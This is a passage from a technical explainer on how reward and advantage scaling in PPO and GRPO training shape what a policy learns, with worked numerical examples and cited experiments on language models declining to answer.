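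They also ran the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every step. Every step then earned the same positive reward, so actions affected the return only by changing the length of the episode. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. On robot-arm tasks that required speed, the same formula failed completely even with 600 expert demonstrations. They fixed the bias by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, and computing returns as if the episode stayed in that state forever. For a constant bonus c, this adds 99c to the c from the final step, which gives the lump sum of 100c that the shaping rule requires. Their algorithm was not PPO, but the bias is in the returns, which PPO also maximizes.

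### Declining to answer

For a language model, replying "I don't know" is much like quitting. Suppose the reward is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering gives an average reward of 2p − 1, which is better than declining only when p is above one half. The advantage of declining is 0 − V(x), where V(x) is the expected reward on question x. This advantage is negative on questions the model usually gets right and positive on those it usually gets wrong.

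If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and declining earns a, then answering has the higher expected reward when the probability p of being correct exceeds (1 + a)/2. The choice therefore depends on where the reward for declining lies between the other two. Adding 5 to all three rewards would change nothing, because each reply gets exactly one of them.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with such rewards using GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same question. The models trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and another language model judged their answers. One version of the reward gave −1 to everything except a right answer, which made declining as bad as being wrong. Three other versions changed the reward for declining. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with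 retrieved documents, and the thresholds follow from the formula above.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays if p exceeds | Declined | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. The share of declined questions rises with the reward for declining, as expected from the thresholds. The differences between rows also give a rough check on which questions the models stopped answering. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 increased declined questions by 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points, so right answers made up about 63% of the net change. This fits a threshold moving from 50% to 75%. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, right answers made up only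 13% of the net change, well below the predicted range of 25% to 50%. These are net differences between separate training runs, so the match can only be loose.

The models declined selectively. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with a reward of 0 for declining did so 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with −1 answered nearly all of them incorrectly. Wei and colleagues also labeled in advance the questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts and rewarded it for declining those, but this brought no improvement with the 0 reward.

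To behave this way, a policy must distinguish questions with a high expected return from questions with a low one, even though its updates contain only relative credit. It can do this by representing its chance p of being right instead of the return itself. The expected return from answering is 2p − 1, so each quantity determines the other.

### Reward models without a zero

For open-ended requests, developers often use a reward model, a network that scores answers and that they train on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The standard method assumes that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

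P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Adding a number b(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x leaves every difference, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. More generally, no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). A score of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

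A prompt-dependent offset b(x) in the reward model's scores is usually harmless in PPO. Every answer to a prompt receives the same offset once, at the end, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. The offset matters when only some replies receive it. Suppose a developer gives declined answers a fixed reward of 0 and scores the rest with the reward model. Then b(x) = 3 favors answering and b(x) = −3 favors declining, although the preference data support neither bias.

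Discounting can have a similar effect. With γ = 0.99 per token, a constant of 10 added to the final reward raises the return at the start of a 100-token answer by about 3.7, but by only about 1.3 for a 200-token answer. A positive constant therefore favors short answers, and a negative constant favors long ones. Setting γ to 1 removes this preference. Scoring declined answers with the same reward model as other answers gives them the same constant.

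## What dividing by the batch standard deviation removes

Batch normalization of advantages removes the units of return exactly. If the advantages in a minibatch have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the policy receives

Ã_i = (Â_i − μ) / σ

Multiplying every advantage by k > 0 turns the mean into kμ and the standard deviation into kσ, so k cancels:

(kÂ_i − kμ) / (kσ) = (Â_i − μ) / σ = Ã_i

Normalization preserves the ratios of deviations from the mean. In the earlier minibatch with advantages 6, 2, −1 and −3, the first action's deviation is five times the second's both before and after normalization. Normalization removes only μ and σ, and anyone who knew them could reconstruct the original advantages. This is a small loss of information with 64 actions, but a nearly total one with two, because any two unequal advantages become +1 and −1.

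Normalization distorts comparisons between minibatches more, because each minibatch has its own μ and σ. A minibatch in which the best action gained 6 points and one in which it gained 0.006 can produce identical normalized advantages. Tasks that share a minibatch keep their relative scale. If half the actions come from copy A with advantages of ±1 and half from copy B with ±1,000, σ is about 707, so copy A's actions get ±0.0014 and copy B's get ±1.41. *Magistral* (2025) normalized over minibatches when training a language model, so easy and hard prompts in the same minibatch also share one scale.

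### One baseline for all states

Subtracting μ works like a baseline with the same value in every state, and it would leave the expected gradient unchanged if μ didn't include the action's own advantage. In a minibatch of N independent samples, that advantage has weight 1/N in the mean, so subtracting μ removes 1/N of the expected gradient. The other samples are independent of the action, so their contribution cancels on average. This leaves 1 − 1/N of the expected gradient, or 98.4% for N = 64, in the same direction. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) derives this factor for groups of samples that share a mean, and notes that normalizing over a batch in PPO also couples trajectories slightly.

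Subtracting the batch mean can reverse the update for a single sample. Suppose the advantages are 6, 0.5, −1 and −1.5. Their mean is 1, so the second advantage becomes −0.5, and PPO makes that action less likely even though it did better than the critic predicted. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue that such reversals hamper exploration. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) avoids them by rescaling positive and negative advantages separately so that both groups have the same average size. This preserves every sign but removes the ratio between a typical gain and a typical loss, which ordinary normalization keeps.

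Subtracting the batch mean μ can reverse an advantage's sign, and sometimes this corrects an error. If the critic underestimates every state by 5 points, an action that is 1 point worse than average has a raw advantage of +4, and subtracting a mean of about 5 gives it the correct sign. With an accurate critic, the true mean is zero and μ differs from it only through sampling noise, typically by about σ/√N, or σ/8 for 64 actions. If the advantages are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, subtracting a mean that far above zero reverses the sign of about 5% of the samples, all of which were already close to zero.

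### A step size that nobody chose

Dividing by σ changes the length of the update. *ResT* (2025) shows that if μ and σ were the true mean and standard deviation under the current policy, the expected update would be exactly the policy gradient divided by σ. *SeeUPO* (2026) states that, in a theoretical form of the policy update, shifting all the advantages by one shared constant and rescaling them by another doesn't change which policy maximizes the objective.

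The batch standard deviation of the advantages, σ, changes during training, so Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, interpret normalization as a step size that adjusts itself. They measured σ on simulated robot tasks and found that in some it fell quickly and then leveled off, while in others it gradually rose. Compared with raw advantages, normalization lengthens the steps when σ falls and shortens them when it rises.

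The effect is greatest when the real differences between actions are small. Suppose the policy already plays almost perfectly, and its advantage estimates vary only because of errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 points. After normalization, these errors have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the useful signal was earlier in training. Qi and colleagues call this "fundamentally problematic" because updates should shrink as a policy approaches the optimum, and recommend using raw advantages. *Muesli* (2021), which describes another algorithm that normalizes advantages, acknowledges that they stay large near the optimum and relies on a falling learning rate for convergence. PPO's reference code also lowers its learning rate to zero during training.

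*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) suggested that dividing by a small σ at the start of training might cause gradient spikes, and tested a version that never divides by less than 1. In this version, advantages keep their original units when σ is below 1.

### The largest credit one action can get

Normalization also limits how much a single action can count. The normalized advantages in a minibatch add up to zero, and their squares add up to N. If one of them is z, the other N − 1 must add up to −z. Their squares then add up to at least z²/(N − 1), which happens when they are all equal. Therefore

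z² + z²/(N − 1) ≤ N, which gives |z| ≤ √(N − 1)

The reference settings for simulated robots listed in the ICLR Blog Track split 2,048 steps into 32 minibatches of 64, so the cap on a normalized advantage's size is √63, or about 7.9. The cap hardly changes if the code computes the standard deviation with N − 1 instead of N. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proved a bound of the same form for running averages. If the newest value has weight β in the averages, its normalized size is at most √((1 − β)/β), which equals √(N − 1) when β = 1/N.

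An action reaches the cap when all the other advantages are equal. If 63 actions have an advantage of 0 and one has a positive advantage, that action's normalized advantage is 7.94 whether the original was 100 or a million. If m of the N actions have the same positive advantage and the rest have 0, each of the m gets √((N − m)/m), which is 3.87 for four actions out of 64. The normalized value then depends on how rare the positive advantage is in the minibatch, not on how large it is.

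A jackpot also nearly erases the differences between the other actions in its minibatch. Suppose a minibatch of 64 actions contains one with an advantage of 1,000, and the other 63 are split about evenly between +1 and −1. The mean is then about 15.6 and the standard deviation about 124. After normalization, actions at +1 get −0.118 and actions at −1 get −0.134, so good and bad actions both get negative credit, and the difference between them shrinks from 2 to 0.016. This only affects minibatches that contain part of the jackpot, but GAE usually spreads an unexpected reward over several earlier steps, and shuffling puts these in different minibatches.

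The cap can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose a state offers a safe action that returns 0 and a gamble that wins 5,000 points with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses 1. The gamble is the better action because it returns about 4 points on average. The policy picks each action half the time, and every minibatch holds 32 samples of each.

| | Share of minibatches | Average push on the gamble's logit |
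|---|---|---|
| Normalized, no win in the minibatch | 97% | −0.50 |
| Normalized, one win in the minibatch | 3% | +0.06 |
| Normalized, overall | 100% | −0.48 |
| Raw advantages, overall | 100% | +1.00 |

Without a win, the lost gambles are 1 point below the safe actions, and normalization turns this small gap into −1 and +1. A win would have to outweigh about 30 such minibatches, but the cap prevents that. The policy therefore learns to avoid the better action. (With raw advantages it would learn to gamble, though only if nothing else limited the rare, huge updates.)

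This does not contradict the proof in *ResT*, which uses the true mean and standard deviation. *ResT* gives the bias from using batch statistics as order 1/N, so it shrinks as batches grow. A minibatch of 64,000 actions would contain about 32 wins, and the average update would favor the gamble. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives noisy minibatch statistics as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches. The bias should be much smaller for rewards without rare extremes.

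### What an entropy bonus makes the policy encode

Many PPO setups add an entropy bonus, β times the entropy H = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus keeps the policy from always picking the best action, and how often the policy ends up picking it depends on the scale of the advantages.

Take one state, treat the advantages as fixed, and let the policy set each action's probability freely. It settles where no shift of probability between actions can increase

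Σ_a π(a) A(a)/σ + βH

A small increase in π(a) changes this sum at the rate A(a)/σ − β log π(a) − β. At the stopping point the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise moving probability to an action with a higher rate would increase the sum. Setting the rates for actions a and b equal gives

log π(a) − log π(b) = (A(a) − A(b)) / (βσ)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a over b. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue et al., 2016) derives the version without normalization, π(a) = exp(A(a)/α − H), where α is the weight of the bonus. Normalization replaces α with βσ. The derivation assumes exact Q-values and a policy with a separate entry for every state and action, so the result holds only approximately for a neural network.

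Suppose two actions differ by 2 points, σ is 4 and β is 0.25. Multiplying all rewards by 10 then has very different effects with and without normalization:

| | Gap between actions | σ | Log-odds, normalized | Log-odds, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Rewards × 10 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 80 |

At log-odds of 2, the policy picks the better action about 88% of the time. At 8, it picks the worse one about once in 3,000 tries, and at 80 it almost never does.

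Without normalization, a policy trained this way stores reward differences in points. Someone who knew β could multiply the log-odds of 8 by 0.25 and recover the gap of 2 points. With normalization, the same calculation gives 0.5, which is the gap in standard deviations. Neither policy stores the level of return in its probabilities. O'Donoghue and colleagues use their formula in reverse to estimate Q-values from a policy, but they have to add V(s) because the probabilities determine only the advantages.

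Even the gap measured in standard deviations is hard to interpret, because σ is computed over the whole minibatch and includes estimation error. If extra noise with a standard deviation of 3 raises σ from 4 to 5, the log-odds fall from 2 to 1.6, so noisier estimates make the policy more random. If the policy becomes more deterministic in other states and σ falls to 1, the log-odds rise to 8, although nothing has changed in this state.

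With a single state, two actions, no noise and a large batch, σ equals the gap times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the better action. The gap therefore cancels out of the formula for the log-odds, leaving only p and β. As p approaches 1, σ shrinks and normalization amplifies the remaining advantages. The entropy bonus can balance the advantages only if β is at least about 1.5. With a smaller β, the policy keeps moving toward certainty. The reference settings for β are 0.01 for Atari and 0 for simulated robots. In realistic tasks, noise and other states keep σ from vanishing, so a small bonus has more influence.

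Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) object in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that normalized advantages give return a fixed weight against entropy "regardless of whether rewards are within reach". If the policy has not yet found any reward, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise until it outweighs the entropy bonus and exploration stalls. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, instead divides advantages by the spread of returns, measured as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles and smoothed over time. If returns range over 100 points and the actions in a state differ by 1 point, their scaled advantages differ by only 0.01, so the entropy bonus can keep the policy exploring. DreamerV3 never divides by less than 1, so it does not scale up advantages when the spread of returns is small. Asked about the code on GitHub (DuaneNielsen, 2023, *Normalizing advantages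 or returns*), Hafner replied that weighing entropy against returns scaled by the spread of advantages "makes less sense".

Developers often train language models with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, the same formula applies, but it gives the change in log-odds relative to the reference model. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward, normalization divides the task reward and the penalty by the same σ. Multiplying only the task reward by 10 then makes it ten times as strong relative to the penalty, so the task reward's scale still matters.

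### What Adam already cancels

Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, the units of reward may hardly matter even for raw advantages, because PPO's usual optimizer also rescales them. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m̂) and squared gradient (v̂), and changes the weight by

learning rate × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Multiplying all gradients by c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so c cancels in Adam's update, m̂/(√v̂ + ε), if the small constant ε is negligible. A separate policy network trained on copy B with raw advantages would therefore take steps of the same size as one trained on copy A, whereas plain gradient descent would make the steps on copy B 1,000 times as large.

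Normalizing the advantages removes a jump in gradient size immediately, however, while Adam adapts to it over many updates. With Adam's default settings, v̂ averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates and m̂ over the last 10. If the policy discovers a new source of reward and a steady gradient becomes ten times as large, the steps grow to about 5.2 times their former size within 20 updates. After 1,000 updates, or about three PPO iterations in the robot settings, they are still about 25% too large.

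Adam also weakens the argument that raw advantages let updates fade near the optimum. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) notes that a small ε lets Adam counteract shrinking gradients, while a larger ε preserves more of the shrinkage. PPO's reference code sets ε to 10⁻⁵ instead of Adam's default of 10⁻⁸, so it should rescale very small gradients somewhat less. Kingma and Ba note that steps also shrink near an optimum because the gradients become mostly noise, which averages out in m̂ but not in v̂. This also happens with normalized advantages.

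Scale still matters when the policy's gradient is combined with another gradient before Adam rescales the sum. This happens with entropy and KL terms, and with a critic that shares layers with the policy. Advantage normalization can't help with the critic, because the critic's loss is still measured in points. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that the critic's updates to the shared layers can grow with the square of the scale of returns, because both the prediction errors and the output weights that carry them back to those layers grow with the scale. In copy B, the critic's gradient could therefore become up to a million times as large as in copy A, while the policy's stayed the same. Adam would shrink the sum, and the shared layers would learn almost entirely to predict returns.

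Gradient clipping is a third case. The limit of 0.5 on the gradient's length doesn't scale with rewards, so gradients computed from raw advantages reach it sooner when rewards are large. In the gamble example, if the policy's only weights were the two logits, clipping would reduce a push of about 39 from a winning minibatch to 0.35, and the average push would again favor the safe action, even with raw advantages.

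### Reward scaling, reward clipping and PopArt

Three other operations also deal with the scale of reward, but they remove different information:

| Operation | Divides by | What the critic learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization of advantages | Standard deviation of the minibatch's advantages | Returns in points |
| Reward scaling | Running standard deviation of discounted reward sums | Returns in standard deviations |
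| Clipping rewards to their sign | Each reward's own size | Number of positive rewards minus negative ones, discounted |
| PopArt | Running standard deviation of returns | Returns in points, through a normalized output |

Reward scaling, which the reference code uses for simulated robots, keeps a running sum R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum over training so far. It then clips the result to between −10 and 10. A reward of zero stays zero. Once the standard deviation estimate has settled, multiplying all rewards by 10 changes nothing for either network, apart from tiny numerical effects. Reward scaling therefore removes the original units for the critic as well as the policy, whereas advantage normalization removes them only for the policy. Hsu and colleagues suggest that scaling helps because it brings rewards closer to the size of an untrained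 critic's outputs. The divisor changes during training, so the same reward can count for more early on than later.

Clipping rewards to their sign removes the ratios between rewards, and no later step can restore them. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points but counts as 1 after clipping. Two items worth 10 points each would then count for more than the ghost. The policy learns to maximize the frequency of rewards instead of their sum, and Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Return-based Scaling* that this can prevent it from learning the best behavior.

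Van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt to make such clipping unnecessary. It normalizes the critic's targets with a running mean μ and standard deviation σ. The critic's last layer outputs a normalized value n, and the value in points is σn + μ. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the values in points stay the same. For example, with μ = 10 and σ = 4, an output of 0.5 means a value of 12 points. If the statistics change to μ = 20 and σ = 8, PopArt adjusts the layer so that it outputs −1 for the same state, which still means 12 points.

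Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to policies. They normalize both the observed return G and the critic's value before subtracting, so the mean cancels and the policy's credit is (G − V(s))/σ. Unlike in batch normalization of advantages, σ measures the spread of returns, as in DreamerV3, and each task has its own σ. If copies A and B were two tasks for one policy, their credits would have the same scale, whereas with batch normalization copy B's credits would dominate any minibatch they shared.

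The policy and critic in Hessel and colleagues' network shared all layers except their outputs. PopArt keeps the average and scale of each task's returns in μ and σ, outside those layers, so the critic's loss no longer pushes the shared layers to represent returns in points. It still pushes them to represent which states have higher returns than others in the same task, and by how many standard deviations.

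## Normalizing within groups of answers to one prompt

PopArt gives each task its own scale. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Wei and colleagues used in the experiments on declining to answer, gives each prompt its own scale and baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training a critic, which for a language model is typically a second network as large as the policy. In late 2026, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues) described GRPO as widely adopted for reasoning models and agents.

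For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers, often 8 or 16, and a checking program or reward model scores them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the credit for answer i as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token in the answer gets this credit, and the rest of the update uses PPO's clipped objective, usually with a separate KL penalty. The group mean replaces the critic's estimate of the prompt's expected reward.

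Normalizing over the minibatch removes one scale shared by all prompts, while normalizing within each prompt's group of answers also removes offsets and scales that differ between prompts. If a reward model scores every answer to one prompt 3 points too high, or doubles the gaps between them, the normalized advantages stay the same.

Take two prompts with eight answers each, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The policy gets one answer right on the first prompt and four on the second. To isolate the effect of the division, all versions below first subtract each prompt's own mean:

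| | One right of eight: right / wrong | Four right of eight: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 0.88 / −0.13 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
| Division by the batch standard deviation | 2.06 / −0.29 | 1.18 / −1.18 |
| Division by the group standard deviation | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1.00 / −1.00 |

The batch version multiplies all 16 credits by 2.36. The group version multiplies the harder prompt's credits by 3.02 and the other's by 2.

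### The success rate is visible in the credits

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)). In a large group, a right answer therefore gets a normalized advantage of (1−p)/√(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p), and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)), as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) write in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1−p and −p.

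| Success rate p | With division: right / wrong | Without division: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 / −0.33 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 / −3 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

With only two possible rewards, p can be calculated from a right answer's advantage in GRPO, even though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes that advantage as "entirely about the relative value" of an answer compared with others to the same prompt. If the advantage is 3, for example, then p = 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1. This works because a right answer can beat the average by a lot only if the average is low. By contrast, returns in states H and L had no fixed range, so the same advantages could occur at a level of 0.5 or 100.5.

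So when the range of rewards is fixed, the level of return can be recovered from the credits. The same is true of PPO with an accurate critic, where the credits before division by the standard deviation are 1−V and −V. But the credits show only how far the expected reward lies between the worst and best outcomes. They don't determine the reward's zero point or units, because rewards of 5 and 6, or of 0 and 100, would produce the same normalized credits as 0 and 1.

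Even that information is lost when all answers in a group get the same reward, because every credit is then zero, whether all eight answers are right or all wrong.

### Why the policy need not represent p

The credit multiplies the gradient, but the policy network never receives it as an input. Unlike the critic, the policy has no loss that trains it to predict p, so the trained network may not contain p even if p can be recovered from the training signal.

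Most of the information also cancels when the updates for one prompt are added up. At p = 0.1, a tenth of the answers get a credit of 3 and the rest get −0.33, so the right answers have a total weight of 0.3 and the wrong ones −0.3. At p = 0.9 the totals are again 0.3 and −0.3. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For any group with both right and wrong answers, the first update on a batch is

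g = σ × (average score of right answers − average score of wrong answers)

where an answer's score is its ∇log π and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The direction depends on how right answers differ from wrong ones. The credits contribute only the factor σ, which is the same for a success rate of 0.1 as for 0.9.

p is the total probability that the policy gives to right answers, so it is a property of the policy. A developer can estimate it by sampling, but no part of the network has to compute it. The policy could still learn to represent p for other reasons, for example if declining to answer had its own reward, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Probes for expected success can test whether it has.

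With a KL penalty, the success rate can have a lasting effect on the policy's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes an idealized GRPO in which each iteration finds the best policy under the penalty. Dividing its formula for right answers by the one for wrong answers gives

new log-odds of success = reference model's log-odds + 1/(βσ)

where β is the weight of the penalty and σ = √(p(1−p)) comes from the previous policy. This is the formula from the entropy bonus, with a gap of 1 between right and wrong answers and a separate σ for each prompt. With β = 1 and a reference model that also serves as the previous policy, one iteration raises a success rate of 10% to 76%. Without the division it would reach 23%. The old success rate thus influences how far the policy moves, but a prompt at 90% gets the same increase in log-odds as one at 10%.

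### More weight for very easy and very hard prompts

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a "question-level difficulty bias". The standard deviation is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives that question more weight.

The increase is relative to undivided credits. Prompts near p = 0.5 still get the largest updates under both rules, if the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally large:

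| Success rate | Size without division, p(1−p) | Size with division, √(p(1−p)) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 10 |

This reweighting changes the objective. Without division, the expected update for a prompt follows the gradient of p. In a large group, division multiplies this gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)), the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p), so the update follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead. Thrampoulidis and colleagues reach this result, as does *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025). Raising a success rate from 0 to 10% adds 0.64 to the new objective, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20.

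Davis and Recht note that both objectives increase with p, so a sufficiently flexible policy maximizes either one by answering every question correctly. The choice of objective matters when improving on one question makes the policy worse on another. Suppose an update raises one success rate from 50% to 60% and lowers another from 95% to 87%. The undivided objective, which sums the two rates, rises by 0.02. The arcsine objective gains 0.20 on the first question and loses 0.29 on the second, so the update lowers it overall. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, and see no general reason to prefer the arcsine over p.

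They also show that with right-or-wrong rewards, the expected update for a prompt follows the gradient of an increasing function of p, even in small groups. Group normalization therefore cannot make the policy prefer wrong answers on average. This result depends on having only two possible rewards. In the earlier gamble, where there were three possible outcomes and all samples came from one state, normalization reversed the preference.

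### How strong the bias is in small groups

The finite group size caps the weight 1/√(p(1−p)), which would otherwise grow without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, 1/σ lies between 2, for an even split, and 8/√7, or about 3.02, for a single right or wrong answer. Dividing by σ can therefore weight one prompt at most about 1.5 times as heavily as another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured an average 1/σ of 2.84 for a set of hard prompts and 2.43 for easy ones during training with groups of eight, a difference of 17%.

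How often a group had mixed results mattered more. The hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, and the easy ones to 5.26. All G answers in a group get the same result with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, which for eight answers is about 43% at p = 0.1 but under 1% at p = 0.5. Such groups contribute nothing, so hard prompts are often left out of the update, although the division favors them when they do contribute.

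Bay and Yearick estimated both effects on Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems, using the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B over 64 attempts per problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

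In the same simulation, the extra weight seemed to help with hard problems. There were 6,000 problems, each with its own single adjustable parameter. After 150 steps, the quarter that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without. Part of this gap may come from larger steps overall, because σ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the learning rate compensates. The simulation also could not measure any harm from the extra weight to performance on other problems, because no two problems shared a parameter.

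DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples new prompts to replace them. In the simulation it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Discarding these groups saves updates but also gives prompts with extreme success rates more chances to contribute.

### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by the length of each answer. That division favors long wrong answers over short ones by making their penalty per token smaller.

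One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Performance was about the same, but Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by answer length, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation. Removing the division by length is the more likely cause of the shorter answers.

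*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to express its uncertainty faithfully. Removing only the division by the standard deviation improved the average score for numerical statements of uncertainty by 0.06.

Without the division, GRPO's credit is nearly identical to one from an older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers in its group:

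b_i = (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

Because b_i does not depend on answer i, it is a valid baseline. The group mean, like the batch mean, includes the answer's own reward. In a group of four with one right answer, subtracting the group mean gives credits of 0.75 and −0.25, while leave-one-out gives 1 and −0.33. Every leave-one-out credit is 4/3 times as large. In general,

r_i − mean = ((G − 1)/G) × (r_i − b_i)

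This is the same shrinkage as with a batch mean, and it is equal for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. Han and Hu therefore call Dr. GRPO "practically equivalent" to RLOO. But σ differs between prompts, so no single learning rate could undo the division by σ.

Gong and colleagues build on the undivided leave-one-out estimator and choose the group size during training. With a fixed number of answers per update, larger groups estimate each prompt's expected reward better but leave room for fewer prompts. They show that the gradient's mean squared error is lowest at

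G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

Here c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, and c₃ includes the noise from estimating a prompt's expected reward from a few answers. PPO trains a critic to estimate the level of return, while methods without a critic need extra samples to estimate it. On mathematics and coding tasks, models trained with the adaptive group size did better than models trained with fixed sizes.

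### SeeUPO's argument for batch scaling

*SeeUPO* argues that dividing by the group standard deviation also breaks a proof that the policy improves with every update. The proof treats each update as maximizing the true expected advantage minus a penalty for changing the policy, and it requires that this penalty never be negative. If the algorithm divides a prompt's advantages by δ, the penalty for an action with advantage A and probability ratio ρ becomes, within the clipping limits,

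ρA(1 − 1/δ)

For this to be nonnegative, δ must be at least 1 when the advantage is positive and at most 1 when it is negative. Only δ = 1 satisfies both conditions, which means not dividing at all. Batch scaling avoids the problem because it uses the same constant for all prompts, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

The argument is weaker than it first seems. If the policy could change its answers to each prompt independently, scaling each prompt's part of the objective by its own positive constant wouldn't change the best policy either, because each part could be maximized separately. The two kinds of scaling lead to different policies only when changing the weights to improve answers to one prompt can worsen answers to another, as in a language model. Even then, the fact that the proof no longer applies doesn't show that training gets worse.

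In *SeeUPO*'s own experiments, the two hardly differed. Its algorithm subtracts the group mean, and the researchers then compared three ways of scaling the result. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on BFCL v4, where it calls functions over several turns. The scores are success rates averaged over four attempts:

| Scaling | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
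|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 63.60% | 58.00% | 60.80% |
| Group | 62.35% | 58.20% | 60.28% |
| None | 39.91% | 54.25% | 47.08% |

The unscaled version satisfies the conditions of the proof and did worst by far, mainly on AppWorld. These results support scaling the advantages but do not favor batch over group scaling.

### One baseline for a whole answer

In one respect, GRPO removes the level of return less thoroughly than PPO, because it uses the expected reward at the start of the answer as the baseline for every token, while PPO's critic estimates a new value at each token.

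Suppose a prompt has a success rate of 0.1, but halfway through one answer the policy produces the key step and its chance of success rises to 0.9. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the tokens after that point get a credit of 0.9 if the answer is right and −0.1 if it is wrong. With an accurate critic and λ = 1, they would get 0.1 and −0.9. GRPO's credits are 0.8 higher than the critic's in both cases because they ignore the rise in expected reward since the start. A mistake that ruins an almost finished answer therefore gets only a small penalty.

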